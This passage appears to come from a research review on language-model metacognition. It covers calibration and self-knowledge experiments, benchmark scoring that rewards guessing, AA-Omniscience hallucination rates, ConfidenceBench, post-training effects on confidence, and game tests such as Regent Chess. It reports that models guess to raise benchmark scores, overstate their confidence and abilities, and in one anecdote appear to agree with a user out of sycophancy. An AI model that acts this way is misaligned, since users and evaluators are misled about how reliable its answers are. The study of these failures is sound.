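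That measure depends on both how good the model's internal signal is and how well the model uses it. To isolate how well the model uses the signal, Ackerman compared its choice to delegate with how widely it had spread its probability over the options in the first test. The correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. So the better models acted on something related to their own uncertainty, even when that uncertainty poorly predicted whether they were right.

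Several things kept the scores down. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering. When models chose to answer a question, they changed their answer from the first test nearly 30% of the time. Several also delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made its team more accurate than the better of the two players would have been alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science problems and 8.6 on the factual questions.

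Ackerman's second experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can tell which answer it would give. The model sees a question from the first test, but not its earlier answer. The prompt states, truthfully or not, that the earlier answer was wrong and tells the model to choose a different one. Since any change in wording can alter an answer, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the earlier answer was said to be "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. For three GPT models, none of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested, such as random guessing, could account for the results on both sets of questions. When GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it switched to the option it had previously ranked second 73% of the time, according to an interim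 report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*.

### Opting out

Ackerman took the idea of delegation from animal research, where a subject can decline a difficult trial, as the dolphin Natua did with the third lever. Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, ran a more direct version of that test on reinforcement-learning agents and on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The systems were rewarded for telling two stimuli apart correctly and punished for getting it wrong, but they could also decline to choose. If uncertainty guides the decision, a system should decline more often as the stimuli become more alike. The experiment found limited evidence of this.

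Animal researchers have long argued about what such a result means. A subject that has often been punished on similar-looking pairs can learn to avoid them, just as it learns the other two responses, without monitoring its own uncertainty. This objection is especially strong for a reinforcement-learning agent, because its training teaches it which responses are rewarded. Beran (2019) argues that a decade of later work found behaviour in animals that neither associative learning nor outside cues can explain, although important challenges remain. The equivalent evidence for an AI system would be that, among equally similar stimuli, it opts out more often on those it would otherwise get wrong.

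In each trial, Barkan and colleagues offered a language model nine programming tasks, one after another, which it could accept or decline. If it accepted a task, it gained a dollar for success or lost a dollar for failure, and it saw the result before the next offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every task would earn nothing on average.

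Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing. Sonnet's AUROC stayed the same, however, so it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. It made more by being more selective, using the same ranking of tasks as before. A model can learn this kind of caution just by counting its failures, which an outside observer could also do.

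Barkan and colleagues judged that the models' decisions were reasonable given their stated confidence, so the losses came from overconfidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' findings were less favourable, as models hardly changed their readiness to answer when the penalty changed. In Barkan and colleagues' work offers, the penalty was always a dollar, so the models never had to adjust to a new one.

### An answer presented as the model's own

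If a model had special knowledge of its own answers, its confidence should be more accurate for them than for someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that it was less accurate. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions and presented each of the four options in turn as a proposed answer, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. Each time, they asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

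The models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Calibration was also worse, with expected calibration error (ECE) 0.10 to 0.26 higher on average. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8 to 22 points. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without answer options.

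Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between about 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

The researchers presented each of the four options as the model's reply, so most of these replies were answers the model would not have chosen. The extra confidence therefore came from where the answer appeared in the conversation, not from any memory of working it out. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly treats its own replies as reliable, as if it would have written something else had it been unsure. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, which would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

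A simple remedy is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking about it. This improved calibration without retraining. It may do less for detecting errors, because removing extra confidence that is the same for right and wrong answers leaves AUROC unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE, Brier score and average confidence, but not AUROC.

### Where the findings conflict

Moran and Whiting found no self-knowledge in what models stated, while Ackerman found a little in what they chose to do. Ackerman controlled for features of the questions, such as topic and length, but not for how other models did on them. Some of the 0.3 correlation may therefore come from questions being hard for models in general, in ways that topic and length don't capture. The two results would conflict only if Ackerman's effect remained after controlling for other models' results.

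Predicting one's own behaviour is also different from predicting one's own errors. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. This finding is compatible with Moran and Whiting's result, because a model could predict its answer without being able to tell whether it is right. The finding is harder to reconcile with *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), in which even the most capable models had trouble anticipating their own responses. When asked to write a question that they would probably fail, nearly all of them wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer.

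A model can appear to introspect while using only information in its input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from its hidden representations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did at least as well, so the model could have succeeded without introspection. Predictions of accuracy have the same problem, because a model can use a question's difficulty for models in general to predict its own errors, without any information specific to itself.

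Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a model has any private information about its coming errors. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When both models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen's predictions were more accurate than Llama's, probably because Qwen had learned more of the correct answers.

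Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, obtained a similar result with scorers that read hidden representations, but argue that this comparison can hide private knowledge. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A scorer that reads an outside model's representations can therefore predict the target's result by detecting whether the outside model will succeed. To remove this advantage, they trained the scorers on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

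On factual questions, a model's own representations then gave slightly better predictions, with AUROC gains of between 0.015 and 0.034 on two sets of trivia questions. In mathematics there was no gain. This selection puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because any sign of its own success is now misleading. But the disadvantage was the same in mathematics, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A more natural explanation is that models have memorised different facts, while a hard mathematics problem tends to be hard for all of them. Xiao and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right for most questions, but too strong for facts that one model knows and another doesn't.

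Moran and Whiting's pairwise test also depended on questions where models differ, but it found nothing on factual ones. The most likely reason is that they used the models' stated judgements, whereas Ashuach and colleagues used hidden representations. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, compared stated and internal confidence in the same models. They asked 33 vision-language models to predict their accuracy on types of visual task, such as counting objects or reading charts, before attempting any test questions.

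The models' stated predictions were a poor guide to which tasks they would find hard. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% accuracy on average and achieved 87%, but the task on which it expected to do worst was one of its best, at 94%. Given two kinds of task, the open models' predictions identified the harder one 52% of the time, compared with 94% for the average accuracy of other models, with each pair weighted by the gap in accuracy. Other models' performance is therefore a much better basis than a model's own predictions for deciding which tasks to take away from it.

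Kim and Moon then adjusted for how difficult each task was for models in general. They calculated how far each model's accuracy on a task was above or below what the other models' results would suggest, and did the same for its predictions. For the open models, the correlation between these two differences averaged 0.12, which was not clearly different from zero. They next let each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and replaced its predictions with the average probability it gave to its own answers. The correlation rose to 0.26 and was positive for 23 of 26 open models. When the models instead stated their confidence right after answering, the correlation was only 0.13. Information about a model's own ability was therefore available once it had begun to answer, but the stated confidence that a user would see reflected little of it.

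## Answering or declining in tests of factual knowledge

A model may give an answer despite internal signs that it is probably wrong. On *Jeopardy!*, a wrong answer cost Watson money, so Watson did better not to buzz when its confidence was low. Most tests of language models, by contrast, give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models keep guessing.

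### How scoring rewards guesses

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Two models can answer the same 60 correctly but can do no better than chance on the other 40. Model A declines to answer those 40, while model B guesses and gets about 10 right.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Score of A, which declines | Score of B, which guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 70 |
| A third of a point | 60 | 60 |
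| 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| 3 points | 60 | −20 |

Without a penalty for false answers, B looks like the better model, although it gave 30 of them and A gave none. Under such scoring, guessing always has a higher expected score than declining, because whatever a test-taker believes about a question, at least one answer has some chance of earning a point, and declining earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which declining may earn less than a flawed answer. Four of the ten use a language model as the marker, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Other tests specifically measure hallucinations, which are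 plausible falsehoods from a language model. Declining when unsure helps a model do well on those tests, but on the better-known benchmarks, which developers care about more, it will still score lower than a model that always guesses.

This explains why models don't decline, but not why they have false answers to give. Kalai and colleagues trace those to initial training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. They prove that any language model can double as a classifier, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely produced falsehoods would therefore be good at telling valid statements from false ones. Roughly,

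$$\text{rate of false outputs} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misclassified statements},$$

where the classifier faces an equal mix of valid and false statements. If the training text never mentions a set of birthdays, no classifier can do better than a coin toss on them. The misclassification rate is then close to a half, and nearly every birthday the model produces will be wrong.

The bound applies to models that are calibrated in a special sense, meaning that they produce high-probability text about as often as such text occurs in the training data. It does not apply to a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know", which makes no errors. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), uses "calibrated" in a similar sense, so its title does not imply that a model with accurate confidence in its answers has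 to state falsehoods. Such a model could decline whenever its confidence was low.

### Objections to penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating it in the instructions. For example, a model might be told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident and that a wrong answer loses 9 points, the penalty that follows from that threshold.

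The choice of penalty for wrong answers matters less when a test states the confidence threshold for answering. Any penalty can be criticised as arbitrary, since a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a pub quiz, but whatever the stated threshold, the best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds it. Without a stated threshold, a model that often declines to answer will score higher under some penalties, and one that rarely declines will score higher under others. *BAS*, which introduces the Behavioral Alignment Score, avoids choosing a single penalty by adding up results over a continuous range of thresholds.

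Models can now search the web, which reduces hallucinations and the need to guess. But a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers still rewards guessing in those cases. Search may also do little to prevent miscalculations, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Guessing is often useful, which makes penalties for wrong answers harder to defend. A programmer may welcome a doubtful piece of code if running it takes seconds and shows whether it works. A test that penalises every failed attempt would then favour a model that declines over a more useful one that guesses. The case for penalties is strongest where the user has no easy way to check the answer, as with many factual questions.

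The proposal also assumes that models adjust to a stated penalty, which they hardly did in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Adding penalties to a benchmark would therefore reveal this failing, but developers would have to train models using the penalised scores to fix it.

### The AA-Omniscience test

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (the answer is 24.8). Models work without web search or other tools. The instructions tell them that they should answer only if they are confident and that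 declining is better than being wrong.

A second model sorts the responses into $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ declined. The benchmark then reports a net score and a hallucination rate:

$$\text{Net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{Hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and deducts one point for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right.

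The rate applies only to questions that a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 81% does not mean that four in five of its answers were false. GPT-5 at high effort, which had that rate in 2025, answered 39% of the questions correctly. Of the other 61 in every hundred, it answered about $0.81\times61\approx49$ wrongly. The table shows the same calculation for other models. The last row uses newer results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test.

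| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the current leaderboard. Its hallucination rate is higher than that of Claude 4.1 Opus, the leading model in the 2025 paper, yet it gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. This is because it answers far more questions correctly, which leaves far fewer that it could get wrong. The comparison is only approximate because the revised test has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' net scores, so it can't explain the improvement.

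### What the hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis published the latest rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in two posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The leaderboard now also includes a figure for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
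| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The rate mostly reflects how readily a model guesses, and the test does not collect confidence figures, so the results do not show that Gemini 4 Argon has much better calibrated confidence than GPT-6.2 Astra. A hypothetical system with a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and an accurate estimate of that chance, could follow any of three policies.

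| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Decline 80 questions at random | 12 | 8 | 80 | 4 | 9% |
| Decline 30 of the 40 it would get wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 25% |

A perfectly calibrated system that cannot tell the questions apart should follow the first policy, because its 60% chance of being right is above the 50% threshold that a one-point penalty implies. This policy still has the worst possible hallucination rate. Declining at random has the best rate in the table, although it requires no self-knowledge. The third policy requires the system to distinguish questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong, which raises the net score but does not produce the lowest hallucination rate.

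The leaderboard has real cases of this. In early December 2026, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first with 1%. The net score has a milder form of the same weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

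A falling rate is better evidence when accuracy does not fall too. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate at maximum effort from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. If the newer model had declined more questions at random, it would also have withheld some right answers. It probably declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, though new knowledge could have made up for right answers it withheld.

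Google's models changed even more. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate in late 2025 as 88%, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the model still led the test at the time, with a net score of 13. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%. The large companies compete on many of the same benchmarks, so the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise can't by itself explain a gap between 4% and 59%. Developers evidently have a good deal of control over how readily a model guesses.

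Some leaderboards have begun to give credit for declining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its overall ranking and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This combination can lower a model's score when it gives more right answers. Suppose that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question per hundred that it now declines. It would have 80 right answers, 12 wrong and 8 others, so its hallucination rate would rise from 12 in 21 (57%) to 12 in 20 (60%). The extra right answer would add 0.10 points to its overall score, but the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14. The net score does not have this fault, because it always rises when a right answer replaces a declined one.

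### ConfidenceBench

Measuring calibration requires a stated probability for each answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, counting GPT-5 at three levels of effort as three models. A quarter of the questions concerned physical scenes, such as what happens to a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Others asked for precise calculations or for a particular word in a well-known book. The last quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model chose one of four options and stated a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers ran the test three times.

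They scored the probabilities with the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25% will get

$$0.25\times0.75^2+0.75\times0.25^2=0.1875$$

on average. The researchers use this as a baseline, and five of the 15 models did worse. The table adds another comparison, the score each model would have received by stating its own overall accuracy on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
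|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

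The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a better (lower) Brier score, but the difference disappears with rounding and is smaller than the variation between runs. The expected calibration error (ECE) is stronger evidence, since several models had a lower ECE than Gemini. GPT-5 at standard effort had the lowest among the models. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so Gemini could nearly match Claude by being more accurate. Claude's stated confidence added more information, lowering its Brier score by 0.079 compared with stating the same figure every time, while Gemini's lowered it by 0.040.

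A model can score worse than the random baseline and still give informative confidence figures. Random guessers who know that they are guessing are wrong three times in four, which is easier to forecast than the results of a model that is right two times in three. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the baseline, but its confidence was still more informative than a constant figure would have been. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than a constant figure. It gave most of its answers either about 25% confidence or at least 80%, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

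On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence, although they guessed right more often than that. A human volunteer with web access and one minute per question got 28% of these right and had a lower ECE than any model. One person is too few to represent people in general, and all three companies have released newer models since.

### How post-training changes confidence

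Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation after its initial training, often damages calibration. The standard example is GPT-4. Charts OpenAI published in 2023 show that before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave each option on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often that option was correct, but the match was much worse afterwards.

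Kalai and colleagues explain why models are well calibrated before post-training. Initial training penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the text that came next. If the model consistently gave too much probability to some kind of text, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. Post-training usually replaces this penalty with a reward that doesn't correct such errors.

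In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues (2025), whose work Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise, found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. A language model trained on such scores therefore learns to sound confident. This explains overconfident wording and percentages better than the shift in token probabilities. One explanation for that shift, proposed in other work from 2025, is "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on the preferred answer at the expense of alternatives that might be right.

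Post-training also introduces a chat format, which marks who wrote each message, and the format could have been the real cause. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models before post-training, after it but without the chat format, and after it with the format. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities for the four answer letters.

| Model | Before post-training | After, without chat format | After, with chat format |
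|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Average of all six | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training caused most of the loss in calibration, and the format added a little. Accuracy rose by nearly five percentage points over the same steps. The loss varied greatly between models, so post-training does not have a fixed effect on calibration. The effect depends on what developers reward. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the reward during post-training, which greatly improved calibration.

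### Token probabilities and stated percentages

If post-training distorts token probabilities, asking the model for a percentage might work better. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite with the chat format, where the six models' stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61, compared with 0.22 for the letter probabilities.

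Much of this gap comes from the design of the test, which asked for a separate percentage for each of the four options. The letter probabilities add up to about 100% by construction, but the separate percentages added up to 315% on average under one way of asking. That is an average confidence of 79% in options that are right 25% of the time, which guarantees an ECE of at least 0.54. A user normally asks only about the answer the model chose, and the stated figure is much more likely to be right for that answer.

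Small differences in method can reverse comparisons of calibration. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) cites work in which Kim and Kang varied which wording of an answer they scored and what text came before it. In half of the 12 configurations they tested, these choices alone could change which side of a comparison had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). A claim that one source of confidence is better calibrated than another therefore means little without the exact procedure.

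Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested whether confidence figures behave like a consistent set of probabilities. They found that widely used methods systematically fail this test even when they appear well calibrated. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, matters more than calibration for catching errors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' figures for expected calibration error (ECE) don't measure discrimination, so they cannot show how post-training affects it.

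## Language models that play games

In a game, a model can state what it believes about the position and then make a move, and researchers can check the belief against the true state of the game. Joshi points out that existing tests usually cover either what a model believes or how it acts, but not both. A question-answering test scores an answer and the confidence attached to it but doesn't show how the model would act on that confidence, while a game leaderboard records who won but not what the players believed.

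### A hidden royal piece

Ordinary chess has no hidden information, so Joshi designed a variant called Regent Chess, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, the Regent. At the start, each side's king is its Regent. From the fourth turn, a player may secretly transfer royal status to any of their other pieces before making an ordinary move. The king then becomes an ordinary piece, and capturing it doesn't win the game. The player can transfer royal status again after 15 more moves. The software announces check whenever a piece attacks the original king, royal or not, so the announcement doesn't reveal which piece is the Regent. It also logs every transfer, which shows afterwards where each Regent was on every move.

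On each turn, the language model received the board, its past moves and the location of its own Regent. It replied with a move and a short list of squares that might hold the opponent's Regent. It gave each square a probability and assigned the remainder to all other pieces. Its opponent was a fixed program of moderate strength.

Joshi tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most thoroughly, in two batches of games. The model made 62 captures in which it had given the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being the Regent. It was right in 1 of them, with none of 22 correct in the first batch and 1 of 40 in the second.

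At the moment of capture, the model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.1445. Giving every opposing piece the same probability of being royal would have scored 0.0203, about one-seventh as much. For example, if the opponent has 12 pieces left and the captured piece is not royal, the uniform guess of 1/12 adds a penalty of 0.007, while a guess of 70% adds 0.49, about 70 times as much. High-confidence captures accounted for about 99% of the gap between the model and the uniform guess in both batches.

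Captures are a biased sample, as Joshi acknowledges, because the pieces a player can capture are less likely than others to be royal. The 1 in 62 figure therefore makes the model's beliefs look worse than they were in general. But a calibrated player would allow for this and give exposed pieces a low probability. Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn, whether or not it captured anything there. Once both sides had been able to transfer royal status, the model's Brier score was still 0.06 to 0.07 worse than the uniform guess's.

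The Regent may have been impossible to find. The opponent timed its transfers almost at random, and no method that Joshi tried reliably beat the uniform guess, not even a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. The model was therefore at fault for stating high confidence instead of spreading its probabilities widely, but not for failing to find the Regent.

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went through the full set of tests, and it was the worst-calibrated model in ConfidenceBench, so the result may reflect a general fault in this model. Joshi replies that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, but this one did so almost only in high-confidence captures. That reply is weak because the Brier score squares each error, so high-confidence mistakes will dominate the score of any overconfident model.

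Joshi ran a smaller test on four other configurations, counting only high-confidence captures.

| Model | High-confidence captures | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 (2%) | 0–9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 (14%) | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 (29%) | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer replies allowed | 10 | 4 (40%) | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 (50%) | 22–79% |

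A calibrated player would be right in at least half of these captures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is compatible with that, but eight captures are too few to show it was calibrated. Letting Gemini 3 Flash write longer replies changed its rate by about 11 percentage points, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

The stated beliefs also had little visible connection with the moves. Joshi examined 91 captures by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on turns when it had named at least two candidate squares. The captured piece stood on one of the named squares in only 24 cases, about as often as expected by chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model was asked only for its leading candidates. In one game, the model gave two squares 70% and 20% and a third square nothing. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. The piece was the Regent, so the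 model won the game, and a leaderboard would count this like any other win.

Other standard measures can mislead in the same way. With its reasoning turned off, DeepSeek V4 Flash made only legal moves and played about 25 times faster than with reasoning, but only 3.8% of its replies stated its beliefs in a usable form. Tests on isolated positions also overstated reliability. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a valid reply to 89% of isolated positions but on only 61% of turns in real games.

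### Predicting a score at Pictionary

A model can also predict its own score in a game. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with people at a version of Pictionary, in which players guess what a quick sketch shows. Each player started with five practice sketches and learned the right answers. The players then predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right, guessed them without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. In 2024, the researchers tested 164 people once each and two chatbots 30 times each.

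| | Right, out of 20 | Predicted before | Estimated after | AUROC for single guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |

Gemini predicted a score of 10 after seeing the answers to the practice sketches. If it did as badly on those as on the rest, it got nearly all of them wrong and made little use of that evidence in its prediction. Its estimate then rose by more than four sketches during a round in which it got almost nothing right.

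Its confidence in single guesses was more informative, with an AUROC almost as high as people's. But only about 28 of its 600 guesses were right, so this AUROC is imprecise.

ChatGPT-4 predicted its score more accurately than people predicted theirs, missing by an average of 1.5 sketches compared with 3.0. Its estimates afterwards were less accurate than people's, missing by 3.7 compared with 2.4. ChatGPT-4 was confident about largely the same words as people were, with a correlation of 0.88, so its confidence may have reflected how easy a word is for anyone to recognise from a sketch.

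Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It* reproduces the university's press release, which concludes that only people appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That conclusion fits the Pictionary results but not the paper's later studies, which added two Claude models. In a 22-question trivia game, players had to say whether a true figure was above or below a given number.

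| | Average miss, before playing | Average miss, after playing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Both Claude models estimated their scores more accurately after playing, but people did not. In a final study, with questions about life at an unnamed university, Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved again, while those of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly worse. Whether a chatbot learned from playing therefore depended on the model and the task. The newer models Kale tested were usually better calibrated after answering, but Kale measured confidence in each answer. Estimating a total well also requires keeping track of many answers at once.

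### Gemini and the Atari

An anecdote from July 2025 seems to show a chatbot correcting its confidence before a game. The engineer Robert Caruso arranged chess games for ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot against an emulated Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. Both chatbots predicted easy wins and lost. When Caruso discussed the same match with Gemini, it claimed it could "think millions of moves ahead", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini crumbles in the face of Atari Chess challenge*. It later withdrew this claim, predicted that it would "struggle immensely" and recommended cancelling the match. Heise online's *Google's Gemini no longer wants to play chess* stresses that this was one developer's experiment, not a study.

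The order of events suggests that Gemini was agreeing with its user when it withdrew. According to BGR's *Gemini AI refuses to play chess with Atari after hearing ChatGPT lost* (2025), Gemini did not withdraw when it found reports of the other chatbots' games during the chat. It withdrew after Caruso remarked on the "misplaced confidence" of both chatbots and pointed out that Gemini had just made the same prediction. Copilot had also learned of ChatGPT's difficulties before its own game but stayed confident.

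The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* draws a similar distinction for confident errors. A model may fail to recognise that it is wrong, or it may have the relevant information and still give the answer that pleases people. Gemini may also have withdrawn because two similar systems had lost, which is a reasonable basis for expecting a third to lose. Anyone could make that inference without access to Gemini's internal state, and as Kim and Moon found with visual tasks, other models' results can be a better guide than a model's own predictions.

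Repeated trials could distinguish between these explanations. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) measures confidence partly by whether a model keeps its answer when asked to reconsider. A model's withdrawals help identify its errors if it gives up false claims much more often than true ones under the same pressure, but it is only agreeing if it gives up both equally often. A researcher could also tell the model, falsely, that the other chatbots had won. Gemini's single withdrawal isn't enough to show which explanation is correct, and nobody knows whether its revised forecast was right because the game never took place.

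### How well language models play chess

The revised forecast was at least plausible for a chatbot of that time. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 language models play against a program that chose legal moves at random. The models could retrieve the current board and a list of legal moves. In the main comparison of 44 models, those trained for step-by-step reasoning won 45% of their games on average. The others won less than 1% and lost most of their games by failing to produce a valid move or command. Only OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 of its games.

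The strongest models then played a chess engine set to various levels. At low effort, o3 reached a rating of about 758 on a scale tied to chess.com, slightly above the average player there and far below a master. Kolasani and colleagues also used Stockfish to count blunders, which they defined as moves that lower the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini, which has no reasoning training, blundered on 31% of its moves, while o4-mini at medium effort blundered on 4%.

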